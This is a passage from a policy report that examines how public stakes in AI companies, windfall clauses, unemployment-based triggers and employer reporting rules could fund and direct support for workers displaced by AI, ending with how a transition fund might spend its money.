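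The source of the cash is also unclear. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares. If the fund relied on dividends alone, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year for it to receive $350 billion, because private shareholders would get the other half. Schena describes AI companies as "cash-hungry", and they are unlikely to pay anything close to that soon. The fund's managers could choose to sell some shares, but each sale would reduce the public control that the bill is also meant to provide.

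That control would belong to a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would appoint its members with the Senate's consent, choosing from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House submit. No more than four could belong to one party. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. They couldn't own shares in AI companies or work for one for five years after leaving. This is a reasonable attempt at independence, although the president, the majority leader and the Speaker can all belong to the same party.

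The commission would vote the fund's shares and place as many directors as it could on each company's board. Those directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this reduced profits. A public director could vote to delay a dangerous product, even if the delay reduced the next dividend. Sanders accepts this trade-off and wants the public to be able to slow AI down. But it would make the fund's income less predictable, which is a drawback for anyone who mainly wants the fund to support displaced workers.

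Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

### Smaller stakes and individual accounts

OpenAI's version is gentler and much vaguer. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes its proposal for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund could invest in AI companies and other companies that use AI, then pay the returns directly to citizens. Policymakers and AI companies would decide together where the initial money comes from. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

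A more specific version appeared in July. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) describes early talks about a plan in which leading American AI companies would each give 5% of their shares to a government fund modelled on Alaska's. OpenAI's 5% was worth $42.6 billion at the valuation investors had agreed in March. A 4% annual payout would be $1.7 billion, or about $6 per American adult. Sanders's $7 trillion estimate implies that the companies under the bill are worth about $14 trillion together. If they all gave 5%, the payout would be about $100 per adult a year.

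Anthropic proposes giving people individual investment accounts. The US government has begun opening such accounts for children at birth, and Anthropic wants to make them permanent and extend them first to young adults entering work, then to people in the occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. Policymakers could put AI shares in the accounts, and holders could withdraw money for retraining, moving house or earning a credential. An account is harder for a future Congress to divert than a dividend, because each person owns the assets in it. But people who never lose work to AI would also have accounts, so much of the money wouldn't go to displaced workers.

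Britain has fewer large AI companies to take shares in, but its government has a £500 million venture fund that invests in young British companies (UK Sovereign AI Fund, *Backing British AI Startups*). In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, a report from the think tank IPPR, Powell and Jung (2026) want such funds to pay some of their gains to citizens as dividends and as transition support for those most exposed to displacement. They favour public stakes partly because nobody knows whether the profits from AI will go to the companies that develop it or to those that use it.

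At its present size, the British fund couldn't pay a meaningful universal dividend. A 4% payout would be £20 million a year, or 36p for each of about 55 million adults. The same £20 million could give 2,000 displaced workers £10,000 each. A venture fund might also go years without returns to distribute, because young companies rarely pay dividends and many fail.

In *A Piece of the Machine*, Liam Byrne (2026), the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, suggests a cleverer source for the assets. He proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helps to create private value. Electricity is the clearest example. Byrne notes that companies such as Microsoft have been offered grid connections dated as late as 2033. A company might well give up some equity to connect a data centre several years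 earlier.

In a shorter article, *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall*, Byrne (2026) adds planning permission, research funding and government contracts to the list of things the state contributes. The approach has a firmer basis than a general claim on AI, because the government gives something specific in return. However, officials could begin to grant connections to whoever offered the most shares rather than whoever would make the best use of the power. Byrne also hopes a public stake would make people more willing to accept AI. In a King's College London poll he cites, 65% of the British public expected the economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% expected everyone to share them fairly.

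### Could Congress take the shares?

A compulsory transfer on the scale of Sanders's would almost certainly be challenged in court. The bill calls the levy an excise tax on AI "activity". Under the US Constitution, an excise only has to be uniform across the country, but Congress must divide a "direct" tax among the states by population. Dividing this levy that way would be unworkable, because most of the companies are based in a handful of states. Opponents could argue that a tax measured by a company's shares, and paid in them, is a direct tax on property.

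They could also argue that the government is seizing property, which the Fifth Amendment allows only with fair compensation. Courts seldom accept that argument against a tax. But this tax would give the government half the votes as well as half the value, and it would override the company's rules on issuing shares. If a court required compensation, the government would have to pay roughly $7 trillion for a fund that was supposed to cost it nothing.

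A voluntary gift avoids most of these problems, though it also needs some legal work. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted in June that no legal mechanism for a public stake existed, and NBC Palm Springs reports that a deal like OpenAI's would probably need an act of Congress. The government can also buy shares, as it did when it bought 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Schena counts 30 such deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion. The income goes to the government with no set purpose, so even a much larger portfolio wouldn't help displaced workers unless Congress directed the money to them by law.

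### An owner that is also the regulator

A government that owns AI shares loses money when it delays a product or fines a company. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the government would have a reason to make sure the companies never fail. Prospect similarly worries that, under the 5% plan, OpenAI's Sam Altman might consider 5% a bargain if it bought a ban on Chinese competitors or protection from regulation. The magazine also mentions that Norway still licenses oil and gas projects in the rapidly warming Arctic.

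But governments already profit from the companies they regulate, through taxes. Out of $100 in profit, the US government takes $21 at the full corporate rate. A 5% stake in the remaining $79 would add about $4. The 50% stake Sanders proposes would add $39.50, for a total of $60.50. So a 5% stake would increase the government's financial interest by only about a fifth, while Sanders's would nearly triple it.

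The political effect could be larger than expected from these figures. Few voters know how much corporate tax an AI company pays, but voters would notice if their yearly dividend dropped after a regulator blocked a new model. Sanders's bill tries to address this by giving the commission duties other than making a profit and barring it from using the fund to rescue failing companies. Congress could still rescue them with other money, and people who receive dividends would press it to do so.

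Norway's limit on the size of each stake is a simpler protection. A fund that owned 5% of many companies, without special board seats, would have little power over any of them and little reason to protect one in particular. Non-voting shares, which O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for a windfall clause, would work here too. Either choice gives up the control that Sanders considers essential, so a government has to decide whether it wants the fund mainly for income or influence.

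### Falling prices and sudden job losses

If AI companies lost value, the federal government would bear half the loss, because it would own half of each company. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses and not the government, which is misleading. The government wouldn't have paid for its shares, so it couldn't lose money it had put in, but the shares could still lose value. If the $7 trillion fund lost half its value, the yearly payment would drop from $1,029 to about $515.

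The bill bases each year's payout on the fund's average value over that year, which does little to protect payments from a crash. Averaging over five years, as Alaska does, protects them better at first. If the fund were worth $7 trillion for four years and $3.5 trillion in the fifth, the average would be $6.3 trillion and the payment about $926. But that payout would take 9% of the fund's remaining value, and if prices didn't recover, the fund would have to cut payments later or keep shrinking.

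AI shares are attractive as insurance for workers because they should be worth most if AI turns out to be powerful and profitable, which is also when it could displace the most people. If AI disappoints, the shares will fall, but fewer workers should need help. The insurance fails if competition forces developers to sell AI near cost. RAND's worst scenario for the government combines such competition with lasting job losses, and a fund invested in AI developers might then be worth very little. OpenAI's proposal to also invest in companies that use AI would help somewhat, since those companies may keep part of the savings. Even a broad fund would lose value in a general recession, when share prices and employment tend to fall together.

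Individual accounts take decades to grow. At 5% a year above inflation, a $1,000 deposit becomes $1,158 after three years, about a week's pay for a typical full-time American worker, and only $2,407 after 18 years. Even if AI shares gained 20% a year, the account would hold just $1,728 after three years. Anthropic admits that the accounts grow slowly and wouldn't cushion near-term displacement, and says the government should combine them with income support. It wants to open them now because every year of delay makes them less useful.

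Sanders's fund would begin at full size, so it wouldn't have to wait for its assets to grow. It would still have to sell shares during a crisis, possibly at low prices. A transition fund that relied on AI shares would need a reserve of cash or government bonds, or permission to borrow against the shares.

### People in countries without AI companies

All the national plans pay people in the country that owns the fund. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to an American AI system would get nothing from Sanders's fund, while an American who never worked would get $1,000. This fits awkwardly with the bill's findings, which state that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity and that its wealth "must benefit humanity". AI companies trained their systems on books and conversations from all over the world.

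The windfall clause, by contrast, is meant to benefit people everywhere but raises almost nothing before a windfall. A signatory with $2.4 trillion in profits would owe $251 billion, or about $31 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. Sanders's $350 billion payout would come to $43 each if America shared it with the whole world. Neither amount would replace a worker's wages, even in most poor countries. Concentrating the money on the worst-affected people or countries could do far more good.

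The United States could also keep most of its payout and send the rest abroad. A tenth of Sanders's $350 billion would be $35 billion a year, which is generous by the standards of foreign aid. But Congress would have to vote for it every year, and voters who had come to expect $1,000 might resent receiving $900. A windfall clause avoids the annual vote because the contract names the beneficiaries in advance.

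Norway has no leading AI developer, but its oil fund can buy shares in any listed AI company, so Norwegians will receive some of the gains wherever the companies are based. Countries with large pension funds can do the same. Others could copy Byrne's approach and ask for equity in return for electricity, land or public data. The poorest countries have little money to invest and usually little spare electricity to offer, so they would depend on others choosing to share.

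Even then, the money has to reach people. Anthropic cites an estimate from the International Labour Organization, the UN's agency for work, that only 52% of the world's population has any form of social protection, such as a pension or unemployment benefit. That leaves about 3.9 billion people with none. Anthropic urges countries to build the identity, payment and data systems needed to expand coverage quickly. Without them, a global distributor with $251 billion to spend would have no reliable way in many countries to find displaced workers or pay them every month.

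## Signals that would start the payments

A transition fund needs a rule for when to start paying. It could wait for AI profits, as a windfall clause does, or use a displacement trigger, which starts or enlarges payments when a labour market measure crosses a preset threshold. One rule can easily call for payments when the other does not.

Suppose a government wants $60 billion a year, enough to pay $30,000 each to 2 million displaced workers, and relies on a windfall clause with the illustrative 2020 brackets. In a $120 trillion world economy, one company would have to earn about $1.45 trillion:

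(1% × $1.08 trillion) + (20% × $246 billion) = $60 billion

If thirteen companies shared $1.45 trillion in profit equally, each would earn about $111 billion and owe nothing, because payments start at $120 billion. A single company that earned the same amount would owe payments even if the profit came from medicines that no human team could have found and almost everyone who wanted a job had one.

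Profits help identify which companies can afford to contribute, but they don't reliably indicate when workers need the money. A fund that draws on profits therefore needs a separate rule for when to pay workers, and a reserve for years when need is high but profits are low.

### Two rules from ordinary recessions

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people lump-sum payments automatically in a recession, as Brookings' *Direct stimulus payments to individuals* explains. The payments would start when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rose at least 0.5 percentage points above its low in the previous 12 months. Economists now call this threshold the Sahm rule and use it mostly to judge whether a recession has begun.

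The Sahm rule responds quickly to recessions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024), it had triggered by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960. It also triggered in November 1976, but no recession followed, and in July 2024, when the economy was still growing.

Extended Benefits, which Congress created in 1970, is already law. It gives people who have used up their regular unemployment benefits, which last 26 weeks in most states, another 13 or 20 weeks. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, in *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*, list four triggers, of which only the first applies in every state:

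- The insured unemployment rate, which counts only people receiving regular benefits, averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 120% of its average for the same period in the previous two years.
- The insured rate is at least 6%, whatever it was before.
- The ordinary unemployment rate averages at least 6.5% over three months and is at least 110% of its level in the same months of either of the previous two years.
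- The ordinary rate averages at least 8% and passes the same comparison, which adds the last seven weeks.

This programme has a much worse record. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese conclude that it has played "almost no role" in getting money out promptly in a downturn. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, note that national unemployment didn't cross 6.5% until October 2008, ten months into the Great Recession. Congress usually passes emergency extensions too, but the 1991 and 2002 extensions began after the recessions had ended.

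The default trigger is especially unsuited to AI. In 2018, only 28% of unemployed Americans received regular benefits. The insured rate leaves out graduates who have never had a job, and people who use up their 26 weeks drop out of the count, so the rate can fall because people have been out of work for longer. The Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020-47* (2020) lists Arkansas with an ordinary unemployment rate of 7.0% in December 2020 but an insured rate of only 2.6%. The state's extended benefits had ended in October. By the following March, extended benefits were ending in many states where millions of people still couldn't find work, according to the People's Policy Project's *States Should Activate Extended Benefit Triggers* (2021).

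Both rules also compare unemployment with its recent past, so they switch off once a high rate has lasted long enough. This flaw matters more for AI than for recessions. If unemployment rose by 0.1 percentage points a month from 4.4% to 9% and stayed there, the Sahm rule would switch off about nine months after the rise ended, and the 6.5% trigger after about 17 months. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese would remove the comparison with earlier years for this reason. *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions* (2021) finds that Extended Benefits needed ad hoc adjustments to work well even in the Great Recession, when Congress temporarily let states compare unemployment with three earlier years instead of two.

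### One slow rise in unemployment

The table continues the same rise past 9%. With an assumed labour force of 170 million, roughly the size of America's, the number of unemployed people grows by 170,000 each month.

| Rule | Fires after about | Extra people unemployed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Sahm rule | 6 months | 1.0 million |
| Above 5.5% for two quarters | 17 months | 2.9 million |
| Extended Benefits, 6.5% trigger | 22 months | 3.7 million |
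| Extended Benefits, 8% trigger | 37 months | 6.3 million |
| 10% unemployment | 56 months | 9.5 million |

This path is gloomy but not extreme in the current debate. In a press release from Sen. Warner (2025), Senator Josh Hawley cites projections that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. If unemployment rose five times as fast, by 0.5 points a month, the Sahm rule would start payments after about two months, the 6.5% trigger after six and a 10% threshold after twelve, so the choice of rule matters most when displacement is slow.

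Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found a drawback to early triggers when they simulated 18 designs for extending unemployment benefits between 2001 and 2015. Adding a Sahm rule meant that people received the extra benefits, on average, when jobs were easier to find, because the rule can trigger payments while unemployment is low. Congress's improvised extensions were better than the automatic designs at sending money out when the labour market was weakest, for about the same total cost.

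That is a reason to leave the decision to legislators, but emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and in January 2014 the maximum extension dropped from 67 weeks to zero. Congress was also responding to recessions, which are obvious. A slow decline in hiring might never produce a month bad enough to make legislators act.

### What the 2026 proposals would watch

Anthropic sorts its recommended policies into three tiers, for unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks. It chose the unemployment rate as the main trigger because the public understands it and the government measures it regularly. On the path above, the second tier would begin more than four and a half years after unemployment started to rise. The third tier is harder to date because the historical peak could mean the 10.8% of 1982, the 14.8% of April 2020 or the roughly 25% of the Great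 Depression. Unemployment on this path would pass those levels after about five, nine and 17 years.

The tiers describe scenarios rather than draft law, so they probably shouldn't be read as exact thresholds. Anthropic also suggests making Extended Benefits start automatically and uniformly across states, which would help people well before unemployment reached 10%. It also wants governments to watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share, but doesn't say at what level any of these should lead to a change in policy.

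OpenAI's exploratory proposals include safety nets that expand automatically as AI displaces workers. Lawmakers would still have to choose what to measure and what level would trigger the expansion.

One of Senator Brian Schatz's planned bills would start a government-wide response if unemployment exceeded 5.5% for two quarters, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). Regulators and the officials who run grant and loan programmes would then have to prioritise employment. That trigger is fairly early, but the bill would change how officials make decisions and wouldn't by itself send money to anyone.

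Representative Casar's token tax would apply even when unemployment is low, and its rates would rise as unemployment does. PolicyRisk reports that the bill measures unemployment with U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking because they think there is no work for them. If those people add 0.2 points, U-4 would start at 4.6% on the path above, and the rates would begin to rise after about five months. This is the earliest response of any of these designs, and it avoids an all-or-nothing cutoff that a tenth of a point could decide. But a higher rate brings in more money only once companies have paid the tax, so the fund would need to borrow or have savings to spend more as soon as the rates rise.

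Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, has proposed an AI Dividend with a broader set of signals: labour force participation, wage compression, and productivity growth without job growth. These can reveal harm that unemployment figures don't show, though each also changes for reasons unrelated to AI.

Labor force participation falls as the population ages. A government could look only at people aged 25 to 54, but that would leave out most new graduates. Wage compression normally means a narrower gap between high and low pay. That can be good news, as it was after the pandemic, when the gap narrowed because low-paid workers got large raises. A trigger would therefore have to check whether pay at the top was falling. Job growth slows when fewer people immigrate, even if employers want to hire. Requiring two or three of these signals at once would prevent many false alarms, but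 it would also delay the payments until the slowest signal arrived.

### What the signals show now

The largest recent estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and its partner RAISE US. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the two organisations found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in America than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two organisations attribute the gap to employers not hiring, rather than to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

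The 700,000 is a change in actual employment, but the 1.5 million depends on the trend, where small errors add up. For example, if the trend for a group of 50 million jobs is too steep by 0.3 percentage points a year, it creates a gap of about a million jobs after seven years. Technology companies also hired heavily in 2021 and then faced much higher interest rates from 2022, so some decline in office jobs was likely even without AI. The figures are good evidence that something unusual has happened to white-collar work, but much weaker evidence of how much of it AI caused.

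Anthropic's framework cites two studies of young workers, which give better evidence of whether AI is the cause. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson et al., 2025) used ADP payroll records to compare workers in the same firms. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to that of less exposed workers, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Comparing workers within a firm rules out a decline in the whole firm as the explanation, but it can't fully rule out causes specific to certain jobs, such as companies having hired too many junior programmers during the boom.

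The other study, by Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), used a government household survey and found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. But young people were starting jobs in exposed occupations about 14% less often than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant. According to data in Palmer's *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (2026), the job market for some new graduates, particularly in computer science, is now as hard as in a major recession.

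Other researchers find little effect. In 2025, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records, and ruled out average effects of AI chatbots on pay or hours larger than about 1%. Their data end in 2024, before companies widely used AI agents. A study that mainly follows people with jobs could also easily miss people who were never hired.

Some evidence even points the other way. Windfall Trust's newsletter *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* summarises a study by the expense manager Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs. Firms that used AI heavily increased their headcount by 10% to 12% compared with similar firms that adopted it more slowly, and the same was true of their early-career staff. But the Harvard researchers Lichtinger and Hosseini responded that growing firms may simply buy more of everything,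 including AI. The heavy users may also have taken customers from rivals, which then needed fewer people.

AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but its effect on total employment is still uncertain. The unemployment rate may be a poor measure of that effect. Suppose 1.5 million people in a labour force of 170 million lose work when unemployment is 4.4%. If they all look for new jobs, unemployment rises to 5.3%, and the Sahm rule is triggered once the three-month average reflects the increase. If they all stop looking, unemployment barely changes, at 4.44%. If they take worse jobs, it stays at 4.4%. Windfall Trust therefore prefers hiring and participation as signals, and calls unemployment "a lagged lower bound" on the number of people affected.

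### How a job can disappear without a layoff

If an insurer has 200 claims handlers, a fifth of them leave each year to retire, move or change careers, and the insurer uses AI instead of replacing them, 102 will remain after three years. Almost half the jobs will have gone, but the insurer will have dismissed nobody, so there will be no layoff notices or claims for unemployment benefits. The people who would have filled those jobs may be working in a shop or taking another degree, and none of them can identify the job they lost.

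Even when there is a layoff, its cause can be hard to establish. The insurer might dismiss 50 people in a year when it buys an AI system, loses a big corporate client and moves some work to India. To say how many jobs AI eliminated, someone has to estimate how many people the insurer would have kept without it. The insurer's managers may not know, and they might blame AI to look efficient to investors or blame the lost client to avoid bad publicity.

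AI can also displace workers at a company that doesn't use it. If a competitor uses AI to cut its prices and wins the insurer's customers, the insurer might lay off its claims handlers. An honest employer would report that AI played no part in the decision, although the claims handlers would still have their jobs without AI.

### What employers would have to report

The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. Congress, is meant to improve this evidence, but it wouldn't pay displaced workers or set a trigger for payments. Senators Jim Banks, Maggie Hassan, John Hickenlooper and Jon Husted introduced it in December 2025. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 29 July 2026, Clark testified in support of the bill on behalf of Indianapolis's workforce board (*AI Is Not the Story We've Been Told*, 2026). Banks complained that existing statistics often fail to show how AI is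 changing occupations and moving workers between them, according to a news report on his website (Sen. Jim Banks, 2026).

The bill's most direct measure would require some layoff notices to report AI's role. Under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, employers with at least 100 workers must give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. If AI was a "substantial factor", the notice would also have to describe the AI and how the employer used it, estimate the percentage of job losses it caused, and list any efforts to retrain the workers before the layoff. A good-faith estimate would be enough to comply. The Secretary of Labor would have 300 days after the bill became law to explain how employers should decide whether AI was a substantial factor.

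This would produce useful information about large layoffs, but it would leave big gaps. The WARN Act defines a mass layoff as at least 500 workers at one site, or at least 50 if they make up a third of the staff. An insurer that dismissed 200 people across several departments, at a site with 1,000 employees, wouldn't reach either threshold. If it instead closed its whole claims department of 200 people, the law would probably treat that as a plant closing. The insurer would then have to give notice, but it wouldn't have to mention AI, because the new requirement covers only mass layoffs. An insurer that just stopped hiring wouldn't have to give notice.

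Other parts of the bill could help more with those cases. The Census Bureau would try to publish figures on how workers move between at least 15 occupations that AI might affect. Federal surveys would collect data on which tasks AI has changed and how intensively people use it. The Labor Department would publish employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations over two, four and eight years. Each forecast would be a range, and the department would later score it against what happened. This is a good idea, because a government should know how often such forecasts are right before it spends billions based on one.

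AI companies and employers could also share data on AI use voluntarily. The government would have to keep the data confidential and use them only for statistics, so officials couldn't use a company's records to decide whether a particular worker qualified for help. Officials could publish totals, normally at least every six months, and a trigger could use those totals. But companies that choose to share may differ from those that don't, and the trigger could fail if companies stop sharing.

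Another Senate bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require more, covering hiring and unfilled roles as well as layoffs, according to the National Law Review's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). Large companies would report every quarter. A draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would add fines of up to $1 million per violation, CFO Dive reports. Heavy fines make it riskier to hide a job loss, but they may also push lawyers towards the answer that is easiest to defend. Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?* mentions critics who worry about the paperwork and bad publicity for companies that answer honestly.

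Employers in New York have had to report since March 2025 whether AI or automation played a part in a mass layoff, a rule that no other state had introduced before, according to Print & Promo Marketing's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses*. Like the PREPARE Act, the rule depends on employers' own accounts of why they laid people off.

### False alarms and missed shocks

Any threshold will sometimes start payments when nobody needs them and sometimes fail to start them when people do. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* describes the same dilemma for Congress, which could waste money by overreacting or leave workers without support by preparing too little.

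The cost of a false alarm depends mostly on what the trigger starts. If it sends $300 to every adult in America, a mistake costs $81 billion. If it extends unemployment benefits for people who have been out of work for six months, a mistake costs much less, because few people are in that position when jobs are plentiful. An early, sensitive trigger therefore makes sense for support that only people without work can claim, while a universal payment needs stronger evidence.

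In July 2024, a rule meant to detect recessions gave a false alarm. About a third of the increase in unemployment over the previous year came from people entering or returning to the labour force, according to the Congressional Research Service. Their arrival can mislead a recession rule, since people often start looking for work because the economy is doing well. But a rule meant to detect the effects of AI may need to count new entrants who can't find a first job.

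Local triggers produce more false alarms than national ones. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that when a Sahm rule fired on a single state's data, unemployment there often stayed level or even fell over the next six months, partly because early state figures are unreliable. After the national rule fired, unemployment didn't fall in any state, and in about half the cases it rose by at least a percentage point. But AI could displace workers mainly in a few cities with many call centres or software companies, and a national average would hide those losses. A government could use a national trigger and then direct more money to the worst-hit places, so it wouldn't have to detect when the shock began in each one.

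A trigger based on unemployment could miss a large shock. Windfall Trust reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI to temporarily displace a little over 9% of American workers, or about 15 million people, during a ten-year transition. If the losses are spread evenly over the decade and each person takes six months to find another job, about 765,000 are out of work at any time. This adds only 0.45 points to the unemployment rate, which is too little to trigger even the Sahm rule. Some of the 15 million would manage well without help, but others would lose a career and take a large pay cut, and no unemployment trigger would start payments for them.

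### Who announces that the threshold has been crossed

Under the law on Extended Benefits, the Secretary of Labor determines each state's unemployment rate, as the Labor Department's rule in the Federal Register (2016) notes. The department issued the rule to explain how it calculates the comparison with earlier years, which shows that even a simple ratio can be disputed.

The secretary is a political appointee, and announcing that AI had caused a jobs crisis would embarrass almost any government. A law can limit the secretary's discretion by naming the data series, the formula and the date of the decision, but it can't fully protect the agency that produces the data. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. Two months later, a government shutdown stopped the household survey, and the bureau never published an unemployment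 rate for October. A trigger needs a rule for missing months, and perhaps a second data source, such as payroll records.

An individual company can do very little to change the national unemployment rate, which is a strong argument for using it as a signal. Measures that depend on companies' own reports are easier to manipulate, and whether companies overstate or understate job losses from AI depends on who pays. An employer that owes a tax for each job lost to AI will tend to attribute layoffs to other causes. But if the government pays extra to workers displaced by AI, the employer can, at no cost to itself, help its former staff by blaming AI.

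AI companies have useful data on which tasks people give to their systems, and Anthropic publishes some of its own. Anthropic supports reporting requirements for itself and other AI companies, but acknowledges that one company's data is incomplete. If a company has to pay more when a measure rises, someone else should calculate that measure.

### Does it matter whether AI was the cause?

A trigger that requires proof of AI's role directs money to the people the fund was set up to help and costs less. AI companies may also accept a levy for the damage they do more readily than one that covers job losses in every recession. But proof takes time, and mistakes will deny payments to some workers displaced by AI and give them to some who lost their jobs for other reasons.

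Suppose a million people lose their jobs in a year, 200,000 of them because of AI. Officials examine each case, and they recognise 60% of the AI cases and wrongly approve 10% of the others.

| Rule | People paid $30,000 | Displaced by AI but refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone who lost a job | 1,000,000 | None | $30 billion |
| Require proof that AI was the cause | 200,000 | 80,000 | $6 billion |

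The test saves $24 billion, but 80,000 of the 200,000 people who pass it lost their jobs for reasons other than AI, while 80,000 people displaced by AI get nothing. Better investigators would reduce both errors, though they couldn't do much for graduates who were never hired.

The PREPARE Act would fund a study of how a future programme of AI adjustment assistance could quickly decide who qualifies, how much evidence it should require, whether workers should apply individually or in groups, and whether officials could give preliminary approval before they finish checking. Preliminary approval seems particularly promising because a worker could receive money in the first month while the investigation continued. The government would have to decide whether to ask for the money back if it later found another cause for the job loss.

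Casar's token tax mostly ignores why unemployment rises. If an oil shock raised unemployment, AI companies would pay a higher rate even though they hadn't caused it. They could reasonably call this unfair, but nobody would have to decide why each job disappeared. The exception is for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar says that a company running one would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. A company could try to avoid the tax by saying that it used the model to improve its service.

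A claims handler who loses her job to a recession has the same rent to pay as one who loses it to AI. So there is a good case for starting basic support without asking why people are out of work, and using evidence about AI to decide who should finance it or whether a particular occupation needs more.

Instead of relying on individual employers for evidence, a government could compare employment in occupations whose work AI can largely do with employment in otherwise similar occupations, and enlarge the support if the gap exceeded, say, 10% for two quarters. An ordinary recession would hit both groups, so it would set off this trigger less often than one based on unemployment. Officials would have to agree on a list of exposed occupations and update it as AI improves, and a shock to one industry could still mislead them. The 13% gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers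 in 2025 would have crossed a 10% threshold for that group.

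## How a workforce transition fund would spend the money

Suppose an insurer in Florida pays a claims supervisor $80,000 a year until it buys an AI system and lays her off. She spends nine months retraining and looking for work, then takes a job that pays $55,000. She first needs money for rent, then a course that leads to a job, and later some help living on the lower salary. Most proposals adequately address only one or two of these needs.

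### The months without pay

She would start with unemployment insurance, which the states run under federal rules. Florida pays at most $275 a week for at most 12 weeks, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence*. She would receive up to $3,300 in total, with each weekly payment replacing at most 18% of her old pay. She would then have no benefit for the next six months.

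Health insurance makes this worse. The economist Edwards (2026) calls it the main obstacle to any long-term programme for unemployed Americans. The supervisor can usually keep her employer's plan for a while if she pays the employer's share as well as her own. The average employer plan for a family cost about $27,000 in 2025, or more than $500 a week, which is nearly twice her benefit.

*Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a bill that Senator Ron Wyden and three other Senate Democrats put forward in October 2026. The bill would raise unemployment benefits in every state, set national minimum standards, and let benefits last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. It would also create "Transition Wages" for people who lose work to technological change and are learning new skills. Blake reports that these could last up to 26 extra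 weeks, but also cites a Roll Call account of income support lasting up to two years. Even if Florida kept its 12 weeks, the 26-week version would give the supervisor up to 38 weeks of support, almost the nine months she needs.

People have long argued about how generous unemployment benefits should be. A column in Newsday notes that comfortable benefits may keep people out of work longer, but also that benefits keep some people searching who might otherwise give up and move to disability programmes, which cost more. The risk of people staying out of work longer probably matters less if AI has reduced the number of vacancies, because someone else will quickly take any job that one worker turns down.

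### A fund that mostly pays for training

Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July 2026 to create a National Workforce Transition Fund. Policy Soup's *S. 5055 (119th)* (2026) lists it as waiting in the Senate Finance Committee. Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* does not guarantee displaced workers any cash. It includes wage insurance and extra unemployment benefits only as options that a limited pilot programme may test. Most of the other money would go to training, services, employers and better labour market data.

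The supervisor wouldn't have to prove that she lost her job because of AI. The Secretary of Labor would use evidence such as benefit claims, wage records and entry-level hiring to decide which groups get priority. These groups include people receiving unemployment benefits, people whose hours or pay have dropped, recent graduates facing weak hiring, and workers in occupations exposed to AI. She belongs to at least two of them. But priority doesn't entitle her to anything, and the groups are so broad that most applicants at a local office with a small budget could have it.

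That office could give her an individual training account and use it to pay an approved training provider directly. Providers would have to show that they meet standards for how many trainees finish, find work and earn decent pay. Each local area would receive money for these accounts in proportion to its existing federal training grants. If her county gets 0.1% of those grants now, it would get 0.1% of the new money, even if three insurers there had just closed their claims departments.

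She could instead apply to a college for a subsidised degree or certificate in a field that needs workers. Students would pay a third of the cost when they enrol and another third if they don't finish. On a $9,000 course, she would pay $3,000 up front, nearly all of her Florida benefits, and another $3,000 if she dropped out. The second charge gives her a reason to finish, but under the bill she would owe it even if she left early because she had found a job.

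The grants for partnerships of employers, unions, colleges and other local bodies are a better feature. Local boards would favour partnerships whose employers promise to interview or hire people who complete the training. Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* criticises training for workers who lost jobs to trade on the grounds that it was not directly tied to a job opening, so people might never use it. An employer's promise to hire would address that problem, though a promise to interview is much weaker. The fund could also help workers with housing, child care, transport and health benefits while they train.

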